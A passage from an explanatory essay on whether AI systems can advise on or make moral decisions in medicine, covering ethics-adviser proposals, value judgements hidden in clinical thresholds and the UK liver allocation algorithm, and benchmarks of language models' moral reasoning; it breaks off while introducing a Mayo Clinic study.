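For each case, the program subtracts the wrong option's scores from the right option's. In the chemotherapy case, trying again is ahead by 2 on both avoiding harm and doing good, and behind by 2 on autonomy. The program then searches for conditions that fit all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The condition it derived from the chemotherapy case is that an option is preferable if it is ahead by at least 1 on avoiding harm and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy, whatever its score on doing good.

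It derived one such condition from each case, and together they form the rule that a health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to some harm or sacrifice a large benefit. Three possible levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 18 combinations. Under the rule, the worker would accept the refusal in 11 of them and challenge it in seven.

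The rule is sensible, and an ethics committee could discuss it in a way that the committee could not discuss a doctor's hunch. But most of the difficulty is in assigning the scores. If the chemotherapy patient's refusal were scored as fully autonomous, the program's recommendation would be to accept it. The hardest question in the case is whether a man in denial about his cancer is deciding freely, and a person has to answer that for the program.

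The program cannot help the ventilator team, because their patient is unable to refuse anything. The team could ask ethicists to score cases of unconscious patients and derive a new rule from those. But Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can learn a rule only to the extent that ethicists agree on the cases, and that an adviser should return difficult cases to its user. The team would probably get an answer in easy cases but not in the ones they disagreed about.

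The Andersons began with machines that give advice, partly because they expected the public to accept these more readily. In the long term, they wanted machines to follow ethical principles themselves, and so to do things that we had thought only people should do.

### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu would leave the decision with the user. They modelled their proposed artificial adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows all the non-moral facts, can hold them in mind at once, and judges consistently and without bias. Firth's observer has no personal standpoint, but the adviser adopts the user's and works out what she should do given the principles she already holds.

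Many people could not state their principles if asked, so an AI adviser would put a series of cases to the user, infer rules from her answers and store them for later. It could also show her the options ranked by how well they fit her principles. A user who simply wanted to be a good Catholic could instead choose a version that Catholic experts had prepared.

Sometimes the advice would be unwelcome. A user who called herself a utilitarian might learn that she should give half her income to charity. She could then give more than before, settle on giving a third of her income, or decide that she was not a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as a strength, because adjusting principles and judgements until they fit is a respectable way to do moral philosophy.

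An adviser that followed any user's principles would also follow a psychopath's, so they want experts to install "moral filters" that exclude some principles. They suggest, for example, that the adviser might never give advice in favour of killing. They accept that killing is occasionally justified, but think such cases are rare enough that the adviser would still be useful without covering them.

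Decisions that involve killing are not rare in intensive care if withdrawing a ventilator counts as killing. Many doctors and ethicists distinguish withdrawal from killing, while others see no moral difference between stopping treatment and causing death in some other way. Whoever designed the filter would have to take a side. If they classed withdrawal as killing, the adviser would be useless to a team deciding whether to withdraw a ventilator. If they didn't, the adviser would have taken a position on one of the most disputed questions in medical ethics before the team even used it.

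### Whose values?

Even after settling the filter, the team would have to choose whose principles to enter. If each doctor entered her own, the adviser would make her more consistent from one patient to the next, but two doctors with different principles could still get opposite advice about the same man. The differences that Cook and colleagues found among Canadian clinicians could remain unchanged, and each doctor might feel more confident in her position because a computer had confirmed it.

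The principles that matter most are the patient's, and he can't supply them. His daughter could answer the adviser's questions as she thinks he would have, but she would face all the difficulties of predicting a patient's wishes. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that users might share their settings with people close to them, so that a partner's values count in decisions that affect the partner. If the man had done this before his heart stopped, the adviser could have used his settings. But answers about restaurants and recycling, which are among Giubilini and Savulescu's main examples, would be little help in working out how he felt about severe disability.

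MedEthEx avoids this problem by using experts' values. The answers it treats as right came from the project's own ethicist and from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Its advice is therefore the same for every doctor, but experts also disagree, sometimes about the foundations of ethics. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed machine may eventually have a single duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, meaning to secure enough of it. A hospital that bought a program built on that view could get different advice from a hospital that bought MedEthEx.

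*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes combining top-down methods, which start from principles, with bottom-up methods, which start from examples. Its test case is the allocation of donated kidneys, where shared values are easier to justify because patients compete for the same organs and need a common rule. Shared values are harder to justify for the man on the ventilator if nobody is waiting for his bed, because no other patient has a claim to weigh against his own values.

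Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI AS IA*, point out that a company could program an AI adviser to steer users towards choices that benefit the company or its partners. They suggest a certification process, similar to those for human advisers, and want every recommendation to come with a detailed justification. Certification could detect a program that favoured a manufacturer's drugs, but it would help much less in deciding whether a program gave the right weight to a patient's age, because the certifiers might disagree about that.

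### An adviser that only asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an AI that would question the user, as Socrates did, and leave her to find her own answer without recommending one. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could do more than human teaching to improve people morally, but only if it were designed to strengthen their capacity to decide reflectively for themselves, not to influence their behaviour directly.

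Erler and Müller note that a calculator gives people the right answer without making them better at multiplication. An adviser that applies the user's principles might likewise improve her choices while her own judgement stays the same or declines from lack of use. The Socratic assistant is supposed to make her better at deciding without it.

An AI helping the ventilator team might ask one doctor what level of disability she has in mind when she says recovery would be poor, and whether the patient has ever said anything about living that way. It might ask another whether he would give the same answer if the patient were 50. If he said no, it could ask why 20 years should make a difference. The doctors would still have to decide, and they might disagree.

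The proposal's main drawback is that the assistant protects doctors' judgement by not correcting it, so a doctor could answer every question thoughtfully and still reach a conclusion that the patient would have hated. Questions can also lead people, and a system that asked only about the burdens of treatment would push doctors towards withdrawing it. There is also little experience to go on. A researcher told Nautilus that nobody had yet developed the assistant commercially, although companies had contacted Lara about it.

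### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. She can't explain it to anyone else or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. If she then gives up meat, she does the right thing, but not for the right reasons.

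Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, asks why this kind of moral deference seems odd when we take other facts on trust. One explanation she explores is that we have no independent way to check who is reliable about morality. We can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we can check a moral expert's verdicts only by using our own moral judgement, which is what we wanted help with.

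Hills's concern applies most directly to Moor's position. If a system decided to withdraw the man's ventilator and a doctor carried it out, the doctor might be unable to tell his daughter why it was right. Moor could reply that the patient's interests matter more than the doctor's moral understanding. This reply is strong when lives are at stake, and doctors already follow decisions by senior colleagues that they don't fully understand.

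McGrath's point is harder for him to answer, because his whole case depends on knowing that the machine decides better. In the blind comparison described earlier, clinicians would judge the system's reasons by their own moral standards. The comparison could show that the system reasons as they do, perhaps more carefully, but it could not show that the system is right about a question that all the clinicians get wrong.

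A user who knows her own principles can place less trust in an adviser that applies them, because she relies on it only for the application. Someone who chose the Catholic version because she did not know what Catholic teaching required would be trusting experts for the principles and software to apply them. The Socratic assistant gives no verdict, so its user does not have to trust one.

Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, show how the lack of understanding would affect a hospital ward, using a case based on one author's work as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth began refusing his medication. The nurses were distressed by both the risk to his health and the thought of forcing him. The ethicist explained that forcing a patient to take a single life-saving dose can be justified,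 but this patient would have to be forced twice a day, indefinitely, and the treatment could not work in the long run without his cooperation. The staff could then explain to his family why his refusal should be respected.

A program might have given the same recommendation. Byrnes and Robinson argue that, at best, it could have added that respect for the patient's autonomy outweighed the benefit to his health, which they compare to explaining that a football team won because it scored more points. METHAD, a later medical-ethics adviser, represents a case as a network of linked factors. A method of this kind can let staff see how much weight each consideration received, but in Byrnes and Robinson's view it still can't show them why the consideration deserved that weight.

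Byrnes and Robinson also pose a dilemma about authority. If staff are free to ignore the program, they will follow it only when they already agree, and it adds nothing. If they must follow it, nobody can stop its mistakes. The first half seems too strong, because a second opinion from another doctor is optional too, and people often look at a case again when the second opinion differs from the first. Byrnes and Robinson would answer that a human colleague gives reasons, which put pressure on anyone who wants to reject the advice, and can learn details of the case that nobody would enter into a form.

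A language model can also give reasons and answer follow-up questions. Byrnes and Robinson consider using one to explain another program's verdict, but object that the explanation would be a rationalisation after the fact. They compare it to an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then looks up respectable medical reasons to give the patient.

This is a good reason not to trust the obstetrician, but some of the reasons he found may still be good. If one of them applies to his patient, another doctor could recognise this and recommend the operation because of it. Similarly, a nurse who learned from a language model that forced treatment would have to continue indefinitely could see for herself why that mattered, whatever had produced the original verdict. But a fluent model might produce an equally persuasive case for the wrong answer, and how often that happens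 depends on how well such systems reason.

### AI advice as one reason among others

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) thinks a person who consults a system more reliable than she is should add its output to her other reasons, rather than ignore it or let it replace them. If she replaces her reasons with it, she may overlook what the system missed, lose her own expertise, and have nothing to fall back on when it fails. Lange therefore rejects the view that she should rely on the output alone because mixing in her own judgement will only lower her accuracy. He discusses belief in general, but his account can be applied to moral advice.

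Whether these views lead to different decisions depends on what else the doctor knows. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the doctors made 120 bad decisions and the machine made 60. If their errors are independent, the machine will be right and the doctor wrong for about 113 patients, and the reverse will be true for about 53. A doctor who knows only these track records should therefore side with the machine every time the two disagree. Even if she regards its advice as one reason among others, she will make the same decisions as a doctor who defers to it.

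Her own judgement improves matters only if she can tell when she is probably looking at one of the 53. Lange's conditions are useful for this. By default he would have people defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but they should hold back in any of four situations:

- The question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors.
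- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- They have reasons of their own that it plausibly did not take into account.

For the ventilator team, the first condition would often be enough. A system may have proved reliable at predicting whether patients wake after cardiac arrest, but not at judging whether to withdraw their treatment. The doctors could then rely heavily on its prognosis and treat its moral recommendation as a suggestion to examine. The last condition would apply if the man's daughter mentioned that he had sat with his brother through a long coma and said afterwards that he would want every chance too. If nobody had entered that into the system, the doctors would have good reason to set aside its recommendation to withdraw treatment, however good its record.

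## Whether moral decisions can be separated from technical ones

The argument about the professions depends on separating the moral decisions in a job from the technical work, which machines would do. For example, an AI system would estimate how likely an illness is, or how long a patient will live, and a doctor would decide what to do. But if the technical work itself involves moral decisions, people who hand that work to machines also hand over some of those decisions.

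### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that ordinary scientific work contains moral decisions. Many philosophers of his time thought scientists could keep values out of their work. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that these philosophers separated the discovery of ideas from their justification, and allowed only reason and evidence in justification.

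Rudner agreed with these philosophers that some familiar arguments against them were weak. Scientists' values affect which problems they study, but they make that choice before the research starts. Scientists also have prejudices, but a good scientist tries to correct for them. His own argument concerned a step that no scientist can skip:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
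2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

We would want to be very sure that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

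Rudner's opponents answered that a scientist only has to report how probable a hypothesis is, and that other people can decide whether this is probable enough to act on. Their answer matters for AI because many medical systems produce probabilities. But Rudner argued that anyone who reports a probability of 15% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15%, and so has already made the same kind of judgement.

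That reply is hasty, because a forecaster who says 15% may simply be expressing how confident she is, without having accepted any hypothesis about the figure. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she defends a stronger form of his conclusion.

Rudner's point still partly applies when a hospital wants to use the figure. Suppose a system's estimates can be up to three percentage points too high or too low. If doctors treat everyone above 5%, a patient whom the system puts at 15% should get treatment whether her true probability is 12% or 18%. If they treat everyone above 16%, they could wrongly leave her untreated, because her true probability may be 18%. Whether the system is accurate enough to use therefore depends on the threshold the doctors choose.

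### The treatment threshold

Where to draw it follows from how much good the treatment does the sick and how much harm it does the healthy. Let *p* be the probability that a patient is ill. Treating a sick patient gains *B*, and treating a healthy one costs *C*, both measured against leaving that patient untreated. Treatment then has an expected gain of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is worth giving when

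*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and dividing by *B* + *C* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 9 and *C* is 1, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. If *B* is 4 and *C* is still 1, it is 1/5, or 20%.

Under the first setting, doctors treat a patient who has a 15% probability of being ill, because the expected gain (0.15 × 9 = 1.35) is greater than the expected harm (0.85). Under the second, they don't treat her, because the expected gain is only 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 and the expected harm is the same. The prediction is identical in both cases, so whoever set the threshold made a moral decision about her, perhaps years before she became a patient.

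Of 1,000 patients like her, 150 are ill and 850 are healthy. Treating them all helps the 150 and exposes the 850 to side effects without benefiting them. Research can establish how often the treatment works and what its side effects are, but how many healthy people doctors may expose to those effects to help one sick person is a moral question that research can't settle. A threshold of 10% implies that up to nine healthy people per sick person is acceptable, and a threshold of 20% implies up to four.

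Rudner's opponents were partly right, because a system that displays a probability, such as "15%", leaves one important moral decision, the choice of threshold, to the doctor and patient. A system that displays "low risk", or that sends an alert only above 20%, already has a threshold built in.

Letting doctors set the threshold doesn't keep every moral decision out of the system's design, because someone also has to choose which outcome the system predicts. For the man on the ventilator, a system might report a 90% chance of a "poor outcome". If its designers counted severe disability as a poor outcome along with death, they grouped together two futures that he might have regarded very differently. His doctors couldn't separate the two by changing the threshold.

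### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology went further than prediction and recommended cancer treatments. IBM built it with oncologists from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It drew on published research and the patient's records. Oncologists could review its recommendations and discuss them with the patient.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, asked how an AI system like Watson would affect shared decision-making, the ideal that doctor and patient choose a treatment together based on what matters to the patient. She worried that the system's value judgements could be both fixed and hidden. Medicine would then drift back towards paternalism, with a computer instead of a doctor deciding what is best for the patient.

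A ranking of treatments can contain an unstated value judgment, as an invented example shows. Treatment X gives a patient 24 months to live, but she will be badly ill for six of them. Treatment Y gives her 20 months, and she will be badly ill for one. Suppose a month of feeling well is worth 1 to her and a month of bad illness is worth *w*. X is worth 18 + 6*w* and Y is worth 19 + *w*, so X is better only if *w* is more than 0.2.

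A system that ranks treatments by length of survival ranks X first for every patient, which is the same as setting *w* at 1. That recommendation is wrong for a patient who would give up more than five months of bad illness for one good month, even if every survival figure is correct.

McDougall proposed making such systems "value-flexible", so that they would respond to each patient's values and treatment goals. She thought this could support shared decision-making by making doctors and patients discuss those values explicitly. In the example, the system would get the patient's *w* before ranking anything.

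Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had failed to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) later revisited the exchange. Di Nucci was right that an oncologist and a patient can still turn down a recommendation. But advice can contain value judgements too, so separating advice from decisions does not separate facts from values. A patient who knows that the ranking counts every month equally can correct for it, but one who sees only X above Y may mistake the order for a medical finding.

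Value-flexible systems also have limits. A patient may never have thought about her illness in terms of *w*, and one number may not capture what she wants. If her daughter is getting married in June, the months before June matter more to her than the rest, and a system that used only her answers about illness in general would not account for this.

### Who gets the next liver

Patients waiting for the same donated organ need a common rule, unlike cancer patients choosing a treatment. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS), which uses an algorithm to match livers to adults across the country. The scheme covers livers from donors who died from brain injury, about half of the total.

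The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains on its website that the NHS considered three goals for allocating livers. The charity says the goals conflict because "they would each pick a different person". Giving each liver to the sickest patient would minimise deaths on the waiting list. Giving it to the patient likely to live longest would maximise survival after a transplant. The NHS chose the third goal, a mixture of the two, and offers each liver to the person who would gain the most extra life from it.

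That was a moral decision, and people made it openly. To carry it out, statisticians built two models from past patients' records. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes them. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other predicts how long she would survive after receiving the liver on offer. Her Transplant Benefit Score for that liver is the difference between the two predictions over five years.

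Researchers later combined the records of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh with synthetic data, and compared the scores of people aged 25 to 49 with those of people aged 60 or over. The two groups were equally ill on three standard measures of severity, but the older group's median score was almost twice as high.

| Median, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
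|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the prediction that older patients would die much sooner without a transplant. Predicted survival *with* a transplant is nearly the same in both groups because the score doesn't count any time beyond five years (about 1,826 days).

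The five-year limit can change who gets the liver. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 25 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without one and 12 years with one. Counting only the first five years, the younger patient gains 2.6 years and the older one 4.3, so the older patient gets the liver. Counting their whole lives, the younger patient gains 22.6 years and the older one 11.3, so the younger patient gets it.

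The five-year limit determines whether a young person's later decades count, though it may have looked like a technical choice. There are technical reasons for a limit, since predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach. The result is also not clearly unjust. After the scheme began, more livers went to older patients, but death rates evened out across age groups and fewer people died soon after joining the list. Someone who cares most about preventing those early deaths could defend the result.

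Part of the dispute is factual. The researchers in Edinburgh warned that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate, so younger patients may be in more danger than the score implies. Better data could settle whether the predictions are accurate, but not whether the score should count the years after the fifth.

Patients have raised both points. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for independent experts to check the algorithm, for its calculation to be made public, and for a review of the weight it gives to age. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease usually diagnosed in the twenties or thirties. In *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement on a draft of the official review, PSC Support backed the draft's recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable,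 take account of quality of life, and let patients appeal against their priority.

The review has finished, but its recommendations have not yet taken effect. In November 2025, statisticians were working out what effects the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the work was moving to implementation. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the organisation's way of matching livers to patients.

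### Setting the values in advance

A defender of separation can accept all of this and propose making the values explicit. People would choose and publish the goal, the time limit and the threshold before the machine applied them, so humans would still make the moral decision, but earlier. Rudner similarly thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they made, and that making them unconsciously left part of the scientific method out of control.

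Open rules have the advantage that people can see what to object to. NHS Blood and Transplant used to place children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Doctors and families protested that children were waiting five times longer than adults, and The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the organisation then agreed to give children much higher priority. The liver scheme had no such rule against younger patients. Their disadvantage came from survival estimates, so it was much harder to spot.

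Publishing the main goal is therefore not enough, because a working system has many smaller settings. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* describes several. The scheme randomly assigns about 10% of the livers that reach its main stage to patients with less common conditions, known as variant syndromes, and the other 90% to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. Whoever chose 10% decided each group's chance of getting a liver at that stage. In 2023, after discussion in the scheme's oversight committees, staff set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in some of the models, although it had been statistically significant.

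Settings can also change without anyone deciding that they should. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which affected how many patients appeared on that scheme's matching lists. Staff removed the change eight days later. Even if a committee approves every value in a system, someone still needs to check that the system is using them.

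Setting values in advance works best for decisions that recur in much the same form, such as which patient to offer a donated liver. People can argue about the rule, watch its effects over several years and revise it. This approach works less well for cases nobody anticipated.

During the pandemic, from 27 March to 9 July 2020, British transplant centres could consider a liver for any of their patients, not only the one the algorithm had named. The designers in 2018 had not planned for a pandemic, and people had to recognise that the ordinary rule no longer suited the circumstances.

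An individual patient's circumstances can be just as hard to foresee. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) argues that general guidelines cannot fully cover a patient's circumstances and wishes, so doctors must be free to depart from them and are sometimes obliged to. Suppose a hospital had a rule to withdraw ventilation when a patient's chance of waking fell below 2%. If one such patient's son was due to land from Australia the next morning, almost any doctor would wait a day. The hospital could add an exception for travelling relatives, but another family would need a different exception.

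This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it holds only as long as doing so leads to better outcomes. The same paper defends doctors' freedom to decide purely as a means to the patient's good, and accepts that hospitals may restrict that freedom if something else serves the patient better. A system that took the son's flight into account and suggested waiting would weaken the case for leaving exceptions to doctors.

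### Choices that nobody wrote down

Rules set in advance miss other moral choices because nobody recognises them as choices. The man's doctors might use software that never recommends anything and has no threshold to publish, but it could still affect whether he lives.

Software defaults are one way technical choices can shape moral decisions. If the software continues treatment until a doctor enters an order to stop, a busy team will tend to continue. If it schedules a discussion about withdrawing treatment for the tenth day, the family will have it then, whether or not they are ready. Both settings might be mistaken for administrative conveniences.

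The options on the screen matter as well. If a designer simplified the Amsterdam model's display by dropping the one-week trial, an unsure doctor would see only two options, both of which she might think premature. She could still order a trial, but she would have to think of it herself.

Summaries are the hardest of these to deal with. After ten days in intensive care, a patient has a long record, which a language model can reduce to a page. Suppose the page says he left no written instructions but omits a nurse's note that, during an earlier stay, he told her he never wanted to go through this again. The doctor who reads the page will weigh his case without the best evidence of what he wanted, even though the model made no recommendation and stated nothing false.

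A hospital can publish its defaults and require every screen to show all the lawful options, but it can't publish a complete rule for summaries. A summary has to leave things out, and what is safe to leave out depends on the decision the reader has to make. The nurse's note is trivial to someone adjusting the patient's antibiotics but vital to someone deciding whether to withdraw his ventilator. Whoever summarises the record for the ventilator decision needs some sense of what matters morally, even if they make no recommendation.

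People design the defaults, choose the options and write the instructions for the summaries, so defenders of human decisions can argue that moral decisions stay with humans. But these people are usually not the professionals the original argument was about. If moral decisions move from doctors to software designers and committees, the prediction that doctors will keep a moral role will be wrong.

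A doctor who only reads the page will never know that it leaves out what the man said during that earlier stay. She might hear about it if she still talks to the nurses.

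## How well AI systems reason about moral questions

A doctor who asks an AI system for moral advice, or lets it summarise a patient's record, relies on it to notice what matters. Later events cannot confirm a moral verdict the way they can confirm a prognosis, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. For example, they have tested whether a system raises the points a philosopher would, and whether its verdict changes when only the wording does. The recent tests concern large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

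*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and eight co-authors, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes between testing a model's moral performance and testing its moral competence. Performance requires only acceptable answers, while competence also requires that the answers be based on the relevant considerations. A student who has memorised the answers to last year's ethics exam can perform well without being competent, and will struggle when the questions change. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May is a philosopher, the paper treats competence as probably the best evidence that a model will keep giving good answers once many people use it.

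Fluent language makes it easy to mistake an imitation of moral reasoning for actual moral reasoning. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) write in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people who read coherent, responsive text infer a mind that understands, much as they might see a face in a cloud. Weizenbaum's users did this with ELIZA, a very simple program. Modern models are far more sophisticated, but they have also learned from a vast amount of human moral argument. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the resulting "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments.

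### Philosophers' checklists

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, scores a model's reasoning, not its conclusion. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote checklists for 1,000 dilemmas. In some, the model advises a person, for instance on whether to eat an unappetising meal a friend has cooked. In others, it has to act, for instance as a research system that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each checklist has at least 20 points, and a second expert reviewed it. The largest share, 39%, concerns whether the model identifies the relevant considerations. The rest concern whether the reasoning is clear, whether it explains how the considerations bear on each other, and whether the advice is useful and harmless.

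Each point has a weight from 1 to 3, which is negative if a good answer should avoid it. Another language model marks the answers. For the man on the ventilator, an invented checklist might have weights of 3 for considering what he has said about living with disability, 2 for admitting that the prognosis could be wrong, 1 for noticing his daughter's distress, and −3 for advising the doctors to mislead her. Ignoring signs, the weights add up to 9. An answer that considers his remarks, notices her distress and avoids recommending deception, but ignores the uncertainty, earns 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 out of 9, or 78%.

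The team tested whether the checklists favoured one conclusion by asking experts to write analyses of 30 cases, with one group defending one option and a second group defending the other. The two groups' scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. A model can therefore score well whichever option it recommends, as the team intended, so a high score does not show that the recommendation was right.

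*MoReBench* tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several models that anyone can download. A model's size and its results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict its score for moral reasoning. Models also reasoned better within some ethical theories than others, and appeared to favour Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) reported scores for newer models on the same checklists. Thirteen models averaged 70.9%, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.0% and GPT-5.4 at 70.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.6%, lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.1%.

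Zhu and Lazar point out that without people doing the same task, nobody can tell whether a score of 70% is above or below human level. The closest human benchmark is the experts' own analyses of the 30 cases, but their scores are hard to interpret because *MoReBench* describes a scale from 0 to 100 while its printed formula runs from −1 to 1. That formula would give the answer in the ventilator example 0.56 instead of 78%. If the experts' scores use the formula's scale, they covered about 77% of the weighted points, slightly more than the best models. If the scores are ordinary percentages, the experts did much worse than the models. The comparison would be rough either way, because the experts had only about 500 words each.

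### When models write the checklist

Zhu and Lazar, both philosophers, argued that the moderate scores reflect the test more than the models. Nobody answering an open question mentions every consideration they know of, and a good answer is selective. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to write the checklist, as the philosophers had done. For 100 of the dilemmas, they measured how much of the human checklist each model's version covered.

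| Model | Human points covered by its checklist | Score for its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three were among the most capable models when Zhu and Lazar tested them, and the other four are far smaller. The two groups do nearly equally well on checklists, where LLaMA 3.1 8B covers more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the large models do much better on open answers.

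The most natural explanation is that writing a checklist tests whether a model knows what people tend to raise in cases of a certain kind. A model can write a long list of items such as "considers everyone affected" without judging which one decides the case. Zhu and Lazar similarly say that the checklist shows what a model knows, while the open answer shows how well it can organise that knowledge into an argument. The list could still remind a ventilator team of something they had forgotten, but they would have to decide for themselves how much a 2% chance of waking should count.

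The models' checklists also had 2.26 times as many unique points, meaning points the other side had missed, as the philosophers' checklists. Zhu and Lazar compared the checklists on the 100 cases where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, a choice that favoured the philosophers. But much of the models' surplus was advice on how to think, such as framing the dilemma fairly or separating facts from assumptions. The models had 2,559 unique points of this broad kind and the philosophers had 542. The philosophers had slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 to 878. Zhu and Lazar accept that someone could deny that advice about reasoning is a moral consideration.

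Zhu and Lazar also thought many points in the original test were too specific, since *MoReBench* told its experts to include only points that most good answers would make. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 points in the public half of the dataset and proposed new wording for those it found faulty, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This changed 44% of the points, and the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

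The jump is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Two of the models being tested rewrote the checklists, and a more general checklist item is nearly always easier to satisfy. An answer about the man on the ventilator might earn credit for "considers the patient's past statements" without mentioning his statement that he sat through his brother's coma, which is the one his doctors most need to hear about. The revised checklists also barely separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the comparison, scored 89.0%, while GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%. Either this kind of moral analysis requires little capability, or the revised test is too easy to detect differences between models.

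### Sixty medical dilemmas

In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, an audit published in October 2026, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues tested how much a recommendation depends on which model a clinician uses. They wrote 60 medical dilemmas, each ending in a yes-or-no question, and put each one three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

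Pairs of models gave the same answer in 79.0% of comparisons. Some of that agreement is due to chance, because models that mostly answer no will often agree even if their answers don't depend on the case. Mitsuyama and colleagues therefore also reported kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Given how often these models answered yes and no, chance would have produced agreement in about 54% of comparisons. The actual 79% is a little over halfway from 54% to 100%, so kappa was 0.55.

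All five models agreed in 32 of the 59 cases that they all answered. In another 13, only Llama-3-8B differed, nearly always by answering no. The other four models therefore agreed in 45 cases, or about three-quarters. In the remaining quarter, the advice a clinician received would depend on which of the four models the hospital used.

These figures don't measure correctness, because the team deliberately set no reference answers. A consistent answer isn't necessarily a good one either. Llama-3-8B gave the same answer all three times in every case, but it also disagreed with the other models most often. Models sometimes reached the same verdict for different reasons. When the researchers compared explanations in seven cases where every model had answered no, the main justifications differed materially in two.

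The cases were also very short, with a median of 18 words, and the three people who wrote and labelled them had no formal training in ethics. No doctors answered the same questions. Cook and colleagues surveyed Canadian clinicians and found wide disagreement about life support, but those clinicians read fuller descriptions and chose from several levels of care. These results therefore don't show that models agree with each other more than doctors do.

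### Five doctors and three models at the Mayo Clinic

In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) compared three AI models' answers with the majority answer of five physicians at the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre. The physicians and models answered yes or no to 44 invented cases about patient autonomy, covering matters such as consent, confidentiality and refusal of treatment. The models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, are now old.

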